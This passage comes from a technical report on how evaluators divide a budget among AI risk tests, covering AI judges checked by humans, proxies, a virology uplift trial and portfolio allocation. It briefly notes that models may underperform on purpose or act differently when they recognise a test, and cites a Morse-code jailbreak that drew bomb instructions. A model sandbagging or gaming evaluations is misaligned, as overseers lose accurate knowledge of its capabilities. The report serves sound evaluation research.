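and an unchecked one simply as F. Suppose the judge gives 0.8, a human gives 0.5 and the probability was 0.1. The correction is −0.3/0.1 = −3. On average, nine similar answers go unchecked for each one that a human checks, so the correction per answer is −0.3, as it should be. This works only if the evaluator records every probability and no kind of answer is exempt from checking.

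In each round, the algorithm tests the current leader and its closest challenger. It stops when the leader's anytime-valid interval lies entirely above every rival's. With 95% intervals, the chance of picking the wrong configuration is at most 5%, however biased the judge is.

The correction comes from prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 to combine a few verified results with many machine predictions. Its basic form is a control variate with the weight β fixed at 1. When human and judge scores are equally spread out, this weight makes the estimate more precise only if their correlation is above 0.5, so later versions choose the weight from the data.

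### How much human checking it saves

Ao and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with four configurations whose true scores were 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. A human check cost 20 times as much as a judge's score. Concentrating human checks where the judge was least reliable cost 48–50% less than checking a fixed 10% of answers and was similarly accurate.

These totals are hard to reconcile with the guaranteed stopping rule. By the paper's own interval formula, separating two configurations that are 0.1 apart takes roughly 1,900 judge scores for each, or about 3,800 in total, but the reported average is 809, including human checks. In a later revision, none of 1,000 runs of the guaranteed rule had stopped within 2,000 rounds. The simulation therefore provides evidence about where to send human checkers, but little about how much testing an evaluator needs to get the guarantee.

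Results on real data also look good, partly because checks can skip queries on which all the configurations agree. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* that the method picked the best model for classifying customer-support tickets in all 40 trials and cut the cost of human checks by about 90%. The later revision compares four configurations on 385 banking queries, each labelled with what the customer wanted. Random checking needed an average of 222 labels to find a configuration within one percentage point of the best. Limiting checks to the 47 queries on which the configurations disagreed reduced this to 28, and choosing adaptively among those 47 reduced it to 24.

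Most of that saving came from skipping queries on which all the configurations gave the same answer. An evaluator deciding whether a model is safe enough can't use this shortcut, because configurations that agree may all be wrong.

Adding a second AI judge also does little to replace human checks. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect norms of research integrity, used two AI judges. Each agreed with the majority of three human annotators about 91% of the time, but they agreed with each other 96% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would have agreed with each other at most about 84% of the time. Both matched the humans least often on covert prompts, so human checks would be most useful there.

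Errors shared by automated judges do not invalidate estimates that rest on human checks of randomly selected items. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), simulated judges all failed together on about 8% of items, and the confidence intervals remained valid. Judge quality affected only how many human labels the method needed.

### Paying for information by the unit

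So far the evaluator has combined two tests of the same answers. Bayesian optimisation can help choose which source of information to use when looking for the best option. In 2017 Matthias Poloczek, Jialei Wang and Peter Frazier proposed a version that gives each source its own cost and unknown bias, then picks the option and source with the highest knowledge gradient per unit cost. Jian Wu and colleagues used a similar rule in 2020 to tune machine-learning models, using short training runs or small samples of the data to approximate full training.

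Suppose one configuration trails the leader by 1, and the evaluator's uncertainty about its value has a standard deviation of 1. A study that would reveal the value exactly costs 100 units of the budget. By the knowledge gradient formula, the study is worth 0.083, or 0.0008 per unit spent. A proxy costs 1 unit. If its correlation with the true value is 0.9, the proxy is worth 0.060 per unit, far more than the study. If the correlation is 0.3, the proxy is worth only 0.00003 per unit, and the study is worth about 25 times as much per unit.

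The rule therefore depends on knowing the correlation. It can also lead to the learning trap, in which nobody spends any of the budget on measuring a proxy's bias.

### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

Biological assistance is a hard case for these methods because the cheap and expensive tests have given very different impressions. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. METR (2026) notes that it remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

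Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial run by the research group Active Site. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The organisers gave 77 of them access to the leading AI models, without the usual safety classifiers, as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet only. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks:

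| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Typical task (statistical model) | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

None of the differences in success rates was statistically significant, although the cell culture result came close (p = 0.059). The last row comes from a pooled analysis of all five tasks, added after the trial. The estimated probability that AI helped with a typical task was about 86%.

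The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve in writing or on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI models multiplied the novices' odds of success by about 4.2 (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9), but the models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. This suggests that novices didn't get the full benefit of the models' ability even on tasks without laboratory work. The benefit was smaller still in the laboratory, but the participants and tasks differed between the studies, so the size of each loss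 is uncertain.

Lack of manual skill is only part of the explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a reanalysis of the Active Site transcripts, carried out by the research organisations SecureBio and RAND. In one task, the original records suggested that 56 people in the AI group had planned correctly, of whom 12 finished. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used a workable plan, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. Many of the failures followed bad advice from the models, and the 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

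### Estimating a correlation from one trial

When experts check an automated judge's scores, each answer provides a pair of results, so an evaluator can collect hundreds of pairs in a week. Learning whether written scores predict help in the laboratory requires a pair for each model or generation of models. The Active Site trial provides only one, for a mixture of models from mid-2025, which is not enough to estimate the correlation. The trial does show that models can score above most experts on written tests and still have a modest effect in the laboratory.

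More trials would only slowly improve the estimate of how well written scores correlate with laboratory results. If four generations of models had both measurements and the observed correlation were 0.9, the 95% interval would run from −0.45 to nearly 1. With ten generations, it would run from 0.62 to 0.98. At a cost ratio of 100, the proxy would lower the variance to 71% of its value without the proxy if the correlation were 0.62, and to 10% if it were 0.98. According to Hong and colleagues, earlier hands-on studies were rare, and most were short or had ten or fewer participants.

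Partial progress within a trial is a cheaper source of pairs, because the organisers can record both the early steps and the final result for every participant. Early steps also provide more information per person. A trial needs about 1,800 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold improvement in an outcome that 6.6% of the control group achieves. It needs about 160 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the same improvement in a step that 40% of the control group reaches.

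But progress through the steps is still a proxy for completing the task. In the Active Site trial, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, yet slightly fewer of its members completed the core tasks.

### Proxies that only screen

An evaluator who doesn't know the correlation can still use a proxy to decide whether the expensive study is necessary. The *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* describes such a rule for engineering failures. It uses an approximate model for the clear cases and runs the full model only when the approximate result is close to the failure boundary. What counts as close depends on the size of the approximate model's errors, so the evaluator needs at least a rough limit on them.

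In the release example from the opening section, the prior probability of danger is 0.2 and perfect information is worth 8. If a definitive study costs 5, studying every model has a net value of 3. Suppose the laboratory also has a free written test that every dangerous model passes and half of the safe models fail. A model that fails cannot be dangerous, so the laboratory releases it without a study. It then studies only 60% of models, which lowers the average cost per model to 3 and raises the net value to 5.

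The screen saves little money when almost every model passes. If only 5% of safe models fail the written test, the laboratory still has to run the study 96% of the time, and the screen is worth 0.2. Written virology tests are now saturated in this way because leading models outscore most experts.

Screening is also risky if dangerous models can score low on the cheap test. In the example, the laboratory does better to study every model if the screen misses more than about 18% of the dangerous ones. A dangerous model might score low because the evaluator set the token limit too low, because the model refused questions that a determined user could get it to answer, or because it underperformed on purpose.

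Forecasts can help show in advance whether the expensive study could change a decision. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered the possibility that a future repeat of the trial would find that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. An increase that large might reasonably lead a developer or government to respond.

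### Old proxies and new models

Multi-fidelity methods, like item response theory, rely on a relationship fitted on past models, which may not hold for a new one. The harm this causes depends on whether the evaluator still runs some expensive tests on the new model.

Suppose an evaluator plans for a correlation of 0.9, with 21 judge scores per human check and a weight of 0.9, but the correlation for the new model is only 0.5. The estimate remains unbiased, and its variance is about 10% higher than if the evaluator had spent the whole budget on human checks. If the correlation is zero, the variance slightly more than doubles. These losses are limited, and the evaluator can anticipate them because the new human checks show how well the judge is performing. If the evaluator instead skips the new checks and relies on the old relationship, and the judge misses a new kind of harmful answer, the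 estimate will be wrong by the full amount of the judge's error. Adding judge scores will then make the estimate look more precise without reducing that error.

The remedy is practical for judges, since a few hundred human checks per model take days, but it is impractical to run a laboratory trial of every new model. Active Site's trial lasted eight weeks, and the paper came out six months after it ended, when newer models were already available. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst case for frontier models.

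The trial is therefore definitive only for the models it included. For a 2026 model, it is another proxy, and the errors that Rodriguez and colleagues found suggest that it tends to understate the risk. An evaluator could use its result as a prior, with a wide margin for higher risk, and pay for a new trial when models stop making the mistakes that held novices back in the last one.

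## One budget, several AI risk questions: a worked portfolio

A release usually raises several risk questions, and a test used on one is not available for the others. The evaluator can calculate the value of each possible split of the budget with the methods already described. The new difficulties are finding the inputs for every question and working out how the decisions affect one another.

### Six inputs for every question

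| Input | Where it could come from in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of danger | Forecasts, and earlier models' results in system cards (the test reports that developers publish with a model) | A new model may break the trend |
| Decision affected | The developer's safety framework | The developer may not act on the result |
| Stakes | Expert elicitation | Experts may disagree by large factors |
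| Tests, with error rates and costs | Past runs for costs, human checks for error rates | Error rates come from older models |
| Correlations with other questions | Experts' judgements about pairs of questions | Few comparable models to check them against |
| Rate of change | Trends across releases | Change comes in jumps |

Costs are the most certain of these numbers because an evaluator can look up the price of a run. Whether a result would affect a decision is less certain, because few of the findings in the Belfer Center's review had led to a documented response.

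The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models could supply some of the rest. The code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits developers to estimating the probability and severity of harm from each risk. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and they may use probability distributions and outside forecasts. However, a developer may express a risk estimate as a word such as "moderate", which would leave outsiders to guess the number.

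Stakes are the hardest input to obtain. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) used elicitation to rank possible areas of work by cost-effectiveness, combining scores from 14 workshop participants with seven other experts' judgements of how difficult each area would be. An average importance score can put risks in order, but it doesn't show whether one is twice or a hundred times as serious as the next.

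### Four tests for two questions

Question A is the release decision from the opening section, with a prior of 0.2, payoffs of +10 and −60, and a test that flags 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. Question B has the same prior and ten times the stakes (+100 and −600), but its only test is right 60% of the time. Suppose that the evaluator can act on each answer separately, because A concerns a coding tool and B a biology assistant, and can afford four tests in total:

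| Number of tests | Value if spent on A | Value if spent on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 16.5 |

Suppose an evaluator adds tests one at a time, each time choosing the one that raises the total value most. All four tests go to A, for a value of 7.3, because a single weak test on B cannot change the decision. Two tests on each question are worth 15.6 (6.0 from A and 9.6 from B), and four tests on B are worth 16.5.

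The evaluator can do better still by looking at each result before choosing the next test. The best policy starts with B and switches to A as soon as the remaining tests can no longer change the decision on B. After two flags, for example, two clear results would only make the counts equal, which is not enough for release. The last two tests are then worth nothing on B but 6.0 on A. This policy leaves at least one test for A about 60% of the time and raises the plan's value from 16.5 to 19.6.

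### How far the answer moves

The prior of 0.2 on B is a guess, and the best fixed split depends heavily on it:

| Prior on B | Best split (A, B) | Its value | Even split | One on A, three on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4, 0 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| 0.10 | 2, 2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.15 | 1, 3 | 28.2 | 22.2 | 28.2 |
| 0.20 | 0, 4 | 16.5 | 15.6 | 14.4 |
| 0.25 | 1, 3 | 11.4 | 9.0 | 11.4 |
| 0.30 | 1, 3 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
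| 0.40 | 4, 0 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 4.8 |

Tests of B are most useful when the prior is close to 1/7, because the evaluator is then almost undecided and even one weak result can determine whether to release B. With a prior of 0.05, the evaluator would release B unless all four results were flags, and with a prior of 0.40, the evaluator would withhold it unless all four were clear.

The other inputs matter as much. With a prior of 0.2, spending everything on B is the best fixed plan only if B's stakes are at least 8.7 times A's. If they are between 1.3 and 8.7 times A's, the even split is best. Few evaluators know a test's accuracy to within five percentage points, and an error of that size can change the best plan. If the test of B is right 55% of the time instead of 60%, four tests of B are worth only 2.4, and the best plan is to spend everything on A.

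Sensitivity analysis can still help, because some plans do reasonably well across the whole range. One test on A and three on B is never more than 2.5 below the best split in the table, whereas the even split falls short by as much as 6.0. If each of the seven priors is equally likely to be right, a split picked at random is worth 9.8 on average, the one-and-three split 12.1, and the best split for each prior 13.2. Choosing a sensible plan from rough numbers therefore gains 2.3 over a random split, more than twice the further 1.1 gained by finding out the right prior before allocating the tests.

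The same pattern often appears in simulated portfolios of business projects. Funding projects by rough estimates of value per dollar, rather than at random, adds more value than refining those estimates afterwards. *Components of Portfolio Value of Information* separates two benefits of better estimates, ranking projects more accurately and excluding bad ones, and identifies conditions under which the ranking matters most. This is a reason for an evaluator with many risk questions to make rough estimates for all of them before paying for a careful estimate of any.

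### When one decision covers both questions

The values so far add up because the evaluator can release the coding tool and withhold the biology assistant. If A and B are two risks of a single model, there is only one decision. Suppose the payoffs from the two questions add together and the two dangers are independent:

| Tests on A, tests on B | Two separate decisions | One release decision |
|---|---|---|
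| 4, 0 | 7.3 | 0 |
| 3, 1 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| 2, 2 | 15.6 | 9.4 |
| 1, 3 | 14.4 | 10.8 |
| 0, 4 | 16.5 | 14.8 |

Before any test, release has an expected value of −4 from A and −40 from B. Even proof that the model is safe on A would raise the total only to 10 − 40 = −30. The evaluator would still withhold the model, so testing A alone has no value.

With a single release decision, the spare tests also lose their value. After two flags on B, the last two tests were worth 6.0 on A when the decisions were separate. Now they are worth nothing, because the flags on B block the release whatever the results on A. They are also worth nothing if B goes well. After three clear results on B, B contributes 51.7 to the value of release, and a single flag on A would reduce A's contribution only to −36.7, so the evaluator would release the model anyway.

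In this calculation, a large benefit on B can outweigh a probable danger on A. The EU code is stricter. A developer may proceed only if each identified risk and the overall risk are acceptable, so one unacceptable risk blocks the release however good the other results are. But the code also lets the developer add safeguards and assess the model again. If a safeguard could make B acceptable, testing A becomes useful again because the model could still be released. After a bad result, the evaluator should therefore find out whether the developer can fix the problem before abandoning the remaining questions.

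### When one answer bears on another

Oil companies face a similar problem when they choose where to drill, since oil at one site makes oil at a nearby site more likely. *Optimal Sequential Exploration* (Bickel and Smith, 2006) works through a simplified version of a real client's choice among six deep-water sites. Every well had a negative expected value by itself, so a company that considered them one at a time would have drilled none, even though the best sequence was worth $14.4 million.

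The company starts with well 3, which has a 53% chance of success but loses $0.55 million on average. If well 3 is dry, the company stops. If well 3 has oil, the chance of success at well 6 rises from 18% to 31%, and the company drills well 6 next. A company that had to commit to a fixed schedule would again drill nothing, because all of the value comes from the option to stop.

An index computed for each well separately cannot produce this policy. If the payoff from a successful well 5 rises from $40 million to $41 million, the best well to start with changes from 3 to 2, even though the figures for wells 2 and 3 stay the same. Wells 2 and 5 are closely related, so the higher payoff at 5 makes a success at 2 more valuable.

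Bickel and Smith also measured the cost of ignoring these relationships in 5,000 simulated cases. Treating the wells as independent lost $15.25 million on average, or 18% of the value available. Using only the probabilities for single wells and pairs of wells lost $0.13 million. This is encouraging for expert elicitation because experts would need to estimate only 55 such probabilities for ten yes-or-no risk questions, rather than 1,023 to cover every combination of answers. However, the simulations used exact probabilities for the pairs, whereas experts would make mistakes. Few AI tests can also establish whether a danger exists with the certainty that drilling a well establishes whether a site has oil.

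An AI evaluator can look for questions that serve the same purpose as well 3, such as whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

### An index for a fixed budget

The Gittins index loses its guarantee when the number of tests is fixed. Goel, Khanna and Null (2008), in *The Ratio Index for Budgeted Learning, with Applications*, studied this case for an evaluator who has h tests and finally picks one option. They proved that no index can be exactly optimal, but found one that is never too far from it. Consider any plan that tests a single option and ends by either choosing or abandoning it. The option's ratio index is the largest value that any such plan can achieve for

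expected payoff / (expected number of tests / h + probability of choosing the option).

With four tests available, one plan for question B is to abandon it after any flag and release it after two clear results. This plan has an expected payoff of 9.6, ends in release 32% of the time and uses an average of 1.56 tests, or 0.39 of the budget, so its ratio is 9.6 / (0.39 + 0.32) ≈ 13.5. A longer plan raises B's index to 15.5, compared with 5.5 for A. An evaluator who follows the ratio index therefore starts with B, which a one-step policy would never test.

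Always testing the option with the highest ratio index achieves at least 22% of the best possible expected payoff. This guarantee is weak for an evaluator with two questions, who can calculate the best plan exactly, but it is more useful with thousands of options. In the paper's example, an advertiser must choose among 100,000 search phrases after paying for only 100 clicks. Goel and colleagues also proved that the Gittins index achieves some fixed share of the best value if β is set to 1 − 1/h, or 0.75 for four tests. Both results assume unrelated options and a single final choice, so they suit a search for the best safeguard better than a check of every hazard.

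### How evaluators choose in practice

Legal requirements determine part of the list. Following the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that a developer who follows it complies with the AI Act. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
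- loss of human control over a model
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at chosen points, such as after a certain amount of training, and widen or deepen the assessment if the results warrant it. Their management must oversee the allocation of appropriate staff, money and computing power. The code gives no formula for dividing these resources between risks.

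Mougan and colleagues report that workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office exposed the same problem for regulators, who have no clear method for deciding when an evaluation is worth its burden. They propose choosing the least burdensome of several equally effective evaluations and moving to more demanding ones only when the early results are worrying or unclear. In their cyber example, a regulator might start with HonestCyberEval, which points the model to the vulnerable code. If the risk looked higher, the regulator could require BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work, or CyberGym, which covers more vulnerabilities but appears to cost the most. This is a sequential policy, but people would use judgment instead of a calculation to decide when to move to a more demanding evaluation.

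Capability thresholds also affect the choice of what to test. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and many proposals of this kind tie specific actions to what a model can do, so those are the capabilities to test. In a 2025 call for proposals, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy gave priority to automated AI research, adaptation to unfamiliar adversarial settings, the undermining of human oversight, and cyberattacks. It chose these by reasoning about how a catastrophe might happen. It also requested research on using cheap evaluations to decide when to run expensive ones.

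The availability of tests also matters. The British and American government institutes used LAB-Bench (a biology benchmark), Cybench and METR's tasks when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Open Philanthropy noted that parts of LAB-Bench were already close to saturation, and that Cybench did not directly test some of the most dangerous cyber skills.

No published case seems to show a developer, regulator or government institute using a formal rule to divide its budget between risk questions. Formal methods are more developed within a single benchmark, where AISI's optstop determines when to stop testing and researchers have tested allocation rules by replaying recorded results.

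The replay closest to a risk portfolio is by Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*. They used 824 recorded runs of an airline booking agent on 70 scenarios and gave each scenario an impact score, from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an irreversible action. Their rule draws a failure probability for each scenario, as in Thompson sampling, and multiplies it by the impact. The table gives the total impact of the failures found, as a share of what an evaluator who knew every result in advance could find:

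| Rule | 50 runs | 300 runs | 700 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform allocation | 25% | 37% | 81% |
| Observed failure rate only | 66% | 70% | 99.9% |
| Failure rate times impact | 82% | 83% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling with impact and scenario features | 86% | 90% | 99.7% |

Most of the gain at 50 runs comes from the simple ranking by failure rate and impact, which agrees with the results on project portfolios. But the measure counts every repeat of the same failure as a new success, so a rule scores well by rerunning a scenario already known to fail. After five failures on one irreversible payment, the evaluator learns little from a sixth. Uniform allocation would have used the 50 runs to try 50 different scenarios.

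*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) has a goal closer to what a safety evaluator needs. It takes prompts that are still unresolved after a few runs and tries to predict which will fail in deeper testing, with up to 150 runs per prompt on one benchmark.

### Objections to a formal rule

The priors are the input most open to criticism. A developer who wants to avoid further tests of B could enter a prior of 0.05, at which four more tests are worth only 1.5. Publishing the inputs would let outsiders repeat the calculation with their own numbers, and a regulator could require a plan that does well across a stated range of priors. Splitting the budget evenly doesn't avoid the problem, because an even split is also a good plan only for some priors. In the earlier table, it is the best plan at only one of the seven values, 0.10.

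Unlisted risks are a more serious objection, because a question that nobody has written down gets no tests. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw that researchers discovered only after its release. It concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. The EU code therefore requires open-ended testing as well as tests for specific risks. An evaluator can reserve part of the budget for open-ended testing, but a value-of-information calculation cannot set the amount, because it needs a prior on a definite question. The method Li and colleagues used for coding agents can at least indicate when more searching is unlikely to find new kinds of failure in similar sessions.

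A formal rule can satisfy a legal duty to cover every category if it gives each question a minimum allocation. Requiring at least one test of each question lowers the value of the best fixed plan from 16.5 to 15.6 with separate decisions, and from 14.8 to 10.8 with a single release decision. The minimum also has to be large enough that the results could change the decision. One test of B would meet a requirement to test every category, but could not change the decision by itself.

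A regulator who wants to know whether this year's models are safer than last year's needs some tests that every model takes under the same conditions. The regulator can spend part of the budget on a fixed core of these tests and allocate the rest based on results as they come in. But developers become familiar with the fixed tests and may train their models to pass them.

Developers may also learn which questions will not be tested. If the rule never selects a question with a low prior, a developer can save money by neglecting the safeguard that kept the prior low. Random audits discourage this. Suppose neglecting a safeguard saves the developer 1, a flag costs them 20, and the audit uses the 80/90 test. Neglect raises the chance of a flag in an audit from 10% to 80%, so keeping the safeguard is better for the developer if the chance of an audit is above 1 / (20 × 0.7), or about 7%.

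With the 60% test, neglect raises the chance of a flag only from 40% to 60%, so the chance of an audit has to be above 25% to deter neglect. Careful developers would also face a penalty in 40% of their audits, so a regulator with a test this weak should confirm each flag by another method before penalizing the developer. Even with an accurate test, audits won't deter a developer who expects a flag to have no consequences.
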